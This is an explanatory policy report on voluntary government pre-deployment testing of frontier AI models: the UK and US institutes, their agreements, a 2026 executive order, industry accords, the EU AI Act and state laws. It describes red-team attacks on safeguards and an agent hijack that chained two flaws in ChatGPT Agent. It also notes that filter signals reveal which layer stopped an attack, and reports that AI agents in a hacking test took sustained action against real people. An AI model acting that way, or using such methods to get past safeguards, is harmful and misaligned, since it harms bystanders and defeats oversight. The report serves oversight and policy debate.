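# Voluntary pre-deployment testing of AI models, and what happens when developers withdraw

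## How voluntary pre-deployment testing works

In voluntary pre-deployment testing, a company that trains AI models lets a government body examine a new model before releasing it. No British or American law requires this. The companies, known as developers or labs, make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with the United States government. Two public institutes, one British and one American, do the testing, and they can examine an unreleased model only with its developer's permission.

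The practice is about three years old and has become fairly routine. By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not yet seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency that houses the institute. Its count may include tests done after release, since it gave no breakdown.)

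### The two institutes and their reasons for testing

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it took its present name in February 2025. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it "is not a regulator", that it offers a secondary check, and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

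The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* archive describes as "pro-innovation, pro-science". It made most of its agreements under that name. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

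CAISI is small and has had unstable leadership. Its budget is $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next director left after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The Associated Press described the second departure as a resignation, but Khanna (2026), in a congressional letter to the Commerce Department, cited public reports that the White House had ousted both directors.

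*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, gives the fullest explanation of why governments test models that developers already test. A developer that grades its own model has an interest in the result, and an outside tester can check its claims. Outsiders also find things that insiders miss. Governments have secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that no company has, and they want early warning of what a new model will let people do. AISI thought the science was too young for a test to serve as a certificate, so test results inform the developer and the government but don't give permission to release the model.

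Both institutes concentrate on severe harms. AISI's initial agenda covered help with chemical and biological weapons or hacking, models acting on their own in ways that escape human oversight, and effects on people and society such as manipulation. AISI also tested safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from assisting with dangerous requests. CAISI's mandate is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples of "demonstrable risks" that CAISI should focus on.

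### One test, from notice to publication

A test begins when a developer tells an institute that a model is coming. AISI cannot test every model, so it picks those that seem likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It gives each company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name so that staff outside the testing team do not learn whose model is coming.

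AISI tries to do most of its work before it receives the model. Its staff design, review and approve the experiments in advance, and they draft the form of the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. They call this preregistration. Only the fine-tuning of prompts and tools has to wait until they have access. Preparing early helps them avoid debating methods during the test window (the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release), which can be short. At this stage the developer decides whether there will be a test, and it alone sets the release date.

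Testers then get access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels. With black-box access, which most outside evaluators get, the tester types requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

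A tester who uses the version of a model meant for the public mostly learns how well its safeguards hold. To learn what the model could do if someone got past them, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. AISI asked for both versions, plus switches to turn safeguards on and off, the ability to fine-tune the model, and regular conversations with the developer's own evaluators. NIST reported that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part. Classified settings matter for weapons work because writing and grading a realistic test of a model's knowledge may require secret information.

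OpenAI described one unusually open case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It said it gave AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for violations. It also said it switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. OpenAI did not have to provide any of this, because in voluntary testing the developer decides whether to give access and what form it takes.

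With the model in hand, testers start with cheap methods and move to expensive ones if the results worry them. Automated question sets come first. Then come tasks in which the model works as an agent, for instance hunting for a hidden "flag" on a target computer, and sessions in which experts probe the model by hand. The slowest method compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as web search. In 2024 AISI thought of these as three tiers:

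| Tier | What testers do | Time AISI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual and tailored work, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly studies with human participants | Several weeks |

Testers spend much of their time on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. The same model may fail a hacking task when asked plainly but pass it with a better prompt, a set of software tools and fifty attempts. A poor result can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the tester didn't do enough to elicit its abilities, and more elicitation is the main way to tell which. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks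 separate.

The timetable above is an ideal, and real testing windows have sometimes been much shorter. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By AISI's 2024 estimates, that is enough time to run the light tier but not to check and report the results, although preparing in advance may have made up some of the shortfall.

The tester can also delay testing. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then resumed most work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

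During or after the tests, the institute tells the developer what it found. OpenAI describes two examples. In July 2025, a CAISI team found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a way to hijack the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In the second example, AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met roughly every week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product settings, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters.

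These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own conduct, and it had every reason to pick cases that went well. Still, the details are specific, and they show that some of the best-documented benefits of cooperation did not depend on catching a problem before release. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it carried out its attacks on the released product. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before a launch.

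The developer decides which findings to act on and then whether to release the model. Neither institute has a veto. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate and has written that it is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". The agreements as announced contain no procedure for stopping a launch if a tester finds something alarming and the developer disagrees.

The last step, which does not always happen, is publication. AISI publishes a selection of its results. It withholds proprietary or sensitive material, as well as the details of its methods, because developers could use them to train their models to beat the tests. Reports can come out after the model's release. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and AISI posted its notice of the joint British and American test on 18 December. AISI was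 still publishing two years later. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, covers tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November 2026, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

### The agreements, from Bletchley to May 2026

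The arrangement grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley in November 2023. On the second day, several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. Three months later Hogarth (2024), the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), announced in *Third progress report* that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly.

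OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal American agreements on 29 August 2024. Each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the US institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of the year.

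The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its emphasis. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also disclosed in the announcement that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name those partners, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The stated focus moved from safety research and ways to reduce risks in the 2024 announcement to national security, classified testing and the state of international competition in the 2026 one. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft announced on the same day as CAISI's agreements.

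The two announcements summarise the American agreements without reproducing them, so the public knows only a few of the terms. The agreements are voluntary. They provide for access to models before and after release, shared research and feedback to developers, and they allow testing in classified settings. The announcements do not define a "major" model or mention a minimum testing period, a duty to supply a helpful-only version, or a notice period for leaving. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a developer that hands over a model three days before launch has broken its agreement.

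In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, with no deadline for finishing the audit. These auditors are hired by the companies and are not government testers, and the accord does not replace the CAISI agreements.

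### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump added a second American channel with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 covers frontier models, and press accounts have described some of its terms imprecisely.

Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack, set a threshold on it, and design a voluntary framework with developers. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government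 to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", not before public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Law firms and reporters have often described this timing more loosely. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, for example, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe access for up to 30 days before a developer releases the model "more broadly", though they then explain that a release to trusted partners comes next.

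Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government could have it from 30 January, which is 30 days before the partners and 91 days before the public. If the developer plans to release the model directly to the public, with no trusted-partner stage, the order specifies no period. The 30 days is a maximum, so offering the government two days would still be consistent with the order.

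How far the White House retreated while drafting depends on which event ends each access period. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, wrote that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release and that the signed order "significantly shortens that time frame". That is right if both periods end at the same event. If the 90 days ran to public release, the two versions could be nearly equal for a model with a two-month trusted-partner stage, as in the example above. The drafting history is also somewhat unclear. According to a note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Either the 90-day figure comes from an earlier version, or the number of days was among the few things that changed in the last week and a half before signing.

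Section 3(c) does not allow the section to be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a participating developer has no legal claim under the order if officials mishandle its model, whatever confidentiality terms it negotiates separately.

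The order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. It also does not name CAISI, though the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is one of several officials whom the three departments must consult. As a result, the NSA judges hacking ability in secret, while CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations under its own agreements. A developer with a strong new model may have to deal with both, as well as with AISI.

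Officials finished the framework by its August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the White House had not released it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake, and that the government has no established criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres carry out the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision.

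### How cooperation can fail

When people say a developer "pulled out" of testing, they may mean any of at least six events, which differ in who made the decision and what remains afterwards.

A developer may never sign a testing agreement. The American announcements of 2024 and 2026 name five developers, which do not include Meta or any Chinese company. The institutes can still test such a developer's models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. But findings made after release cannot prevent downloads that have already happened.

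*Withdrawal* means ending an agreement or leaving a voluntary code altogether. As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have withdrawn from an agreement with either institute. The renegotiation of the 2024 agreements does not count as withdrawal because both sides stayed in them.

*Withholding* is narrower. The agreement stands, but the developer does not give the tester one particular model before release. In September 2026, the press report *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that this was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

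A developer can also hand the model over *late*, so that the tester has it before release but without time for the planned tests. If the tester gets the model only after release, that counts as withholding, because there was no pre-deployment test. Or the developer can *narrow* the access, for example by supplying only the public version where it used to supply a helpful-only one. Late and narrowed access are hard to see from outside. A developer can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model, but readers can't judge how useful the test was unless someone also publishes how long the tester had the model before release and what form of access it was given.

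The sixth case is *withholding at another government's request*. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). As with ordinary withholding, a model comes out that AISI has not tested, but the remedy is different. A British law compelling developers to submit their models would address a company's own reluctance to share, but a company that had promised Washington not to share would have to disobey one government or the other.

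## The case for keeping testing voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing disagree about regulation in general. President Trump opposes federal rules for AI developers and promised on 29 September 2026 to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would handle bad actors, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On this view, the government should pursue misuse and let developers police themselves.

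British officials make a narrower case, that a partner can do things a regulator can't. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute said its work on safeguards was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help "leading developers strengthen the security of their systems".

A developer's signature on a voluntary agreement is poor evidence that it wants testing to stay voluntary. When OpenAI signed its US agreement in 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on" (quoted in Waters, 2024, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*). But by July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent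 testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

### Access beyond a legal minimum

A law has to define what a developer must provide in terms a court can apply, so it would probably set a minimum, such as supplying a working copy of the model a set number of days before release. A company under that legal duty may then do only what is required. Voluntary testing has sometimes gone well past any such minimum, in ways few legislators would have thought to require. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

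The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the institutes' work with developers, attributes more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs to deep access and long engagement. It also mentions real-time signals from safety filters. A tester who sees these signals can work out which layer stopped an attack and try to get around it, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only that the request failed.

This is a good argument that voluntary testing lets developers give more access than a law would demand, but voluntary testing also lets them give less. Anthropic did both in 2025. It had AISI and CAISI test several versions of one safeguard before deployment, but later gave AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A law could set a minimum and still let developers give more. To reject such a law, defenders of voluntary testing have to show that a legal duty would damage the relationship between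 developers and testers that produces the extra access.

### A tester that cannot punish

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that developers speak more freely to a body that has no power over them. A company that suspects a flaw in its model's filters two weeks before launch can get expert help by telling a tester that acts only as an adviser. If the tester could fine the company or block the launch, the disclosure would create evidence, and the company's lawyers would want to say as little as the law allows. CAISI's role fits this argument, since it is industry's main point of contact in the American government for testing, and NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements".

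Defenders of voluntary testing can point to fixes at two companies. OpenAI, for example, took one day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and it made changes after AISI's reports on biological safeguards.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that detect and block jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes tested successive versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and their findings helped the company strengthen its defences. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that government researchers working with the two companies found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

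Voluntary testing has found flaws that developers then fixed, but it is hard to say how often. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 doesn't show how many found flaws or led to fixes. NIST confirms that CAISI's work led to "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but like AISI, it refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details, so the developers choose which improvements to describe.

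These cases also show little about whether voluntary testing makes developers more candid. CAISI's team found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without OpenAI pointing them out. Early access helped, but a law could also require that access. Evidence of greater candour would have to come from cases in which a developer volunteered a weakness that it would have hidden from a regulator, and such cases would rarely become public.

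Even a friendly tester can't remove a developer's other legal risks, which already give a cautious company reason to be careful about what it puts in writing. Duball noted that OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### Methods that change faster than rules

Defenders of voluntary testing have a stronger argument when they say that testing changes too quickly for legislation. When AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026, it was able to change the test conditions and resume most of the tests by about the start of October. If Parliament had fixed those conditions by statute in 2024, it would probably not have foreseen AI agents acting against real people, and it would have struggled to amend the statute as quickly.

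The American agreements allow similar changes. NIST wrote that officials drafted them with the flexibility to "rapidly respond to continued AI advancements", and CAISI renegotiated its older partnerships without needing a vote in Congress. Within a month of Trump's June 2026 order, officials were negotiating voluntary standards with developers, including benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets new models at home and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress hadn't legislated partly because technical advances had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report, and partly because there was no consensus.

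These arguments count against writing test methods into a statute. They have much less force against a law that requires developers to submit to testing and leaves the methods to a technical body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also favoured flexibility, calling in July 2026 for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He was proposing a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as Rubio-Licht (2026) explained in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. That authority is a private organisation that writes and updates its own rules, but American law requires brokerages that deal with the public to join it.

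### The costs of licensing

A licensing system would bar developers from releasing a model until the government approved it. Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", so the administration sees any delay as a serious drawback.

It is reasonable to worry that mandatory testing would delay releases. If CAISI's count of completed evaluations starts with the first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month up to May 2026. At that pace, if a licensing law covered 60 releases a year, CAISI would clear about 24 in the first year and leave about 36 waiting. Chinese developers that release their models outside the United States would not have to wait.

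The queue in this example comes from CAISI's small budget as much as from licensing. A Congress willing to pass a licensing law could also pay for more testers, or limit the law to a handful of the most capable models.

Opponents of licensing also say that it would favour incumbents, because a large company can more easily afford to comply than a start-up can. A law that covered only highly capable models would spare most start-ups, though it would still burden a new company trying to reach the frontier. Three leading developers support some form of regulation, but this doesn't show whether it would favour them, because they may sincerely want outside checks or may expect to cope with them better than their challengers would.

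### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The administration's preference for self-policing took written form in a two-page accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have:

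1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
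4. an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but the White House announced no means of enforcement. According to the accord's text, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

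Supporters see an advantage in starting with a voluntary approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it was "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but warned that questions remained.

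The accord shows how quickly a voluntary approach can expand to more companies. It brought in Meta and Nvidia, neither of which appears in the American announcements of testing agreements. But none of its four steps involves CAISI or any other government tester. An auditor hired under the accord would assess whether a company's controls work, not what a new model can do. Some signers had already taken or promised some of the four steps, according to the NPR report, so the accord may have changed less than it appeared to.

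### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

President Macron of France secured a broader pledge six weeks later. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, governments and companies promised to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down models they control.

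The signatories listed for the Paris declaration vary by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and states that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

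In the Paris Call, the developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could probably keep that promise without changing anything it does. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth and that the signers set no shared limits on risk. But the signers also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and they agreed that a predictable regulatory framework is needed. Many of them seem to see voluntary cooperation as a step toward rules.

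### Whether cooperation was only cheap

Most of the public evidence for voluntary testing dates from 2024 and 2025, when cooperation demanded little of developers. Neither institute could delay a launch, and the best-documented repair took a day. In return for access, a developer got skilled attackers working on its side and could tell customers that two governments had examined its model. This record shows how developers behave when testing suits them, but it is a weak guide to what they will do when a tester wants three more weeks and a rival is about to launch.

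Defenders can reply that developers do make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and Sam Altman said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". This is evidence of restraint, but the Associated Press did not link the halt to any government test, and the halt came one day before the White House meeting, when public alarm was already high. Duball also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing while staff concerns about security went unheeded.

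Another reply is that voluntary commitments can grow. "It is that this is a start," Zuckerberg said of the accord. But if developers keep their promises partly because they expect that breaking them would lead to a law, Trump's opposition to legislation weakens that incentive.

The most persuasive reply is that abandoning voluntary testing would have left the United States with no federal pre-deployment testing at all, since in September 2026 Congress was at an impasse and the president opposed new rules. This is a strong reason to keep the agreements while no law exists, but it doesn't justify opposing a law.

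A direct answer to the objection would be a case in which an institute found a serious flaw and the developer delayed a launch to fix it. The ChatGPT Agent repair doesn't qualify, since the product was already on sale. The work on GPT-5 comes closer, because AISI's attacks continued until the release, but OpenAI's account does not describe a delay.

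## The case for testing required by law

People who want testing required by law mostly accept that voluntary testing has found real flaws. They object that a developer can refuse a test, cut it short or ignore the result without breaking any law. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, argues that developers "can walk away at any time" and that the United States would not tolerate this in other industries that could endanger the public. No developer is known to have ended its agreement, but withholding a single model has much the same effect for that model.

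Sexton compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which American law regulates before they reach the public. But the rules differ between these industries. A drug company needs the government's approval before it sells a new medicine, while a carmaker can sell a vehicle after certifying for itself that the vehicle meets federal standards. A law on AI testing could likewise have the government test models, make developers test their own, or only make developers disclose what testing they did.

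### What goodwill cannot secure

A tester who depends on the developer's permission can't insist on a helpful-only version of a model or enough time to test it. When AISI got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could have complained or declined the test, but declining would have left it knowing even less about the model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised AISI in *Safety first?* (2024), arguing that evaluation practice suited companies better than regulators or the public because companies control access and put commercial and reputational risks first. It wanted AISI's work tied to a regulatory system with powers to compel access and keep unsafe models off the market.

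The argument for required testing is weaker on publication. A tester that needs a developer's cooperation for future tests has a reason to soften its published findings, and a law could remove that reason. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research altogether, so Congress would have to order CAISI to publish as well as order developers to submit to testing.

Critics also say that voluntary testing puts careful companies at a disadvantage. If one developer holds a model back for three weeks of testing, a rival that skips the test can use those weeks to win its customers. A legal requirement would delay both. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants independent monitors inside AI companies and argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation can require them at every company. An American law could cover foreign developers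 that release models in the United States, but it would do little about a Chinese model that people elsewhere download.

The last argument is that a tester who finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon can only warn the developer and other officials. Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She and two colleagues propose civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

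The case for a law rests on the one developer that disagrees with the tester, or that would lose too much by agreeing. This is the hardest point for defenders of voluntary testing to answer. Developers may well act on an alarming result without a law, and OpenAI's halt in September 2026 shows that a company can choose to stop a rollout.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union already requires developers to test some models by law, although it does not require government testing before release. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this class. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

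Article 92 also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a model itself when the documents provided are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or when the office is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it sets a deadline for providing that access.

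Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to give access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the maximum is €6 billion. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

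The Act allows the Commission to test models but does not require it to. No model has to pass a Commission evaluation before release, and the Commission may never request access from a developer that has filed adequate documents. Even with the Act, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 late.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. (The EU's disinformation code gained a similar role under the Digital Services Act that same month.) The chapter on safety and security commits developers to:

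- assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, and send the AI Office a report on the results;
- give evaluation teams suitable access, computing power and time, with at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks;
- bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.

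Twenty business days is four weeks, several times as long as AISI had with Sonnet 4.5. The code requires developers to test their models with outside help, but the outside evaluators do not have to come from a government.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Both companies are still bound by the Act. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to meet Article 55 and show that it does so without relying on the code. A company that refuses to sign a purely voluntary agreement has no such duty.

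### California and New York

American states have chosen disclosure. An earlier and tougher California bill, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the controversy over it partly explains why later state bills emphasised transparency more and liability less.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could truthfully report that no outsider took part and still comply. SB 53 therefore requires disclosure and whatever testing the developer has promised in its own framework, but no government testing.

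Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version that legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. The law now relies on disclosure. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. As in California, they must also follow their own framework.

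Penalties under the state laws are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the caps at between $1 million and $3 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation per day in a June 2026 federal draft. The states also learn of some problems only after they cause harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, while the June draft's definition would not.

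CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus doesn't extend to government testing. Supporters of compulsory testing can cite SB 53 as proof that frontier developers can accept a law, but it is little evidence of how they would respond if a government team demanded an unreleased model.

### British plans

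The British government has promised a law several times. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an independent body. Ministers then delayed the bill, and by mid-2025 Kyle was talking about a broader one that would also cover copyright. AISI still had no statutory right of access in early December 2026.

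A private member's bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, reintroduced in March 2025, would have created an AI authority and required companies to open their systems to auditors accredited by that authority. The bill would not have given AISI its own right to test, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

### Three proposals in Congress

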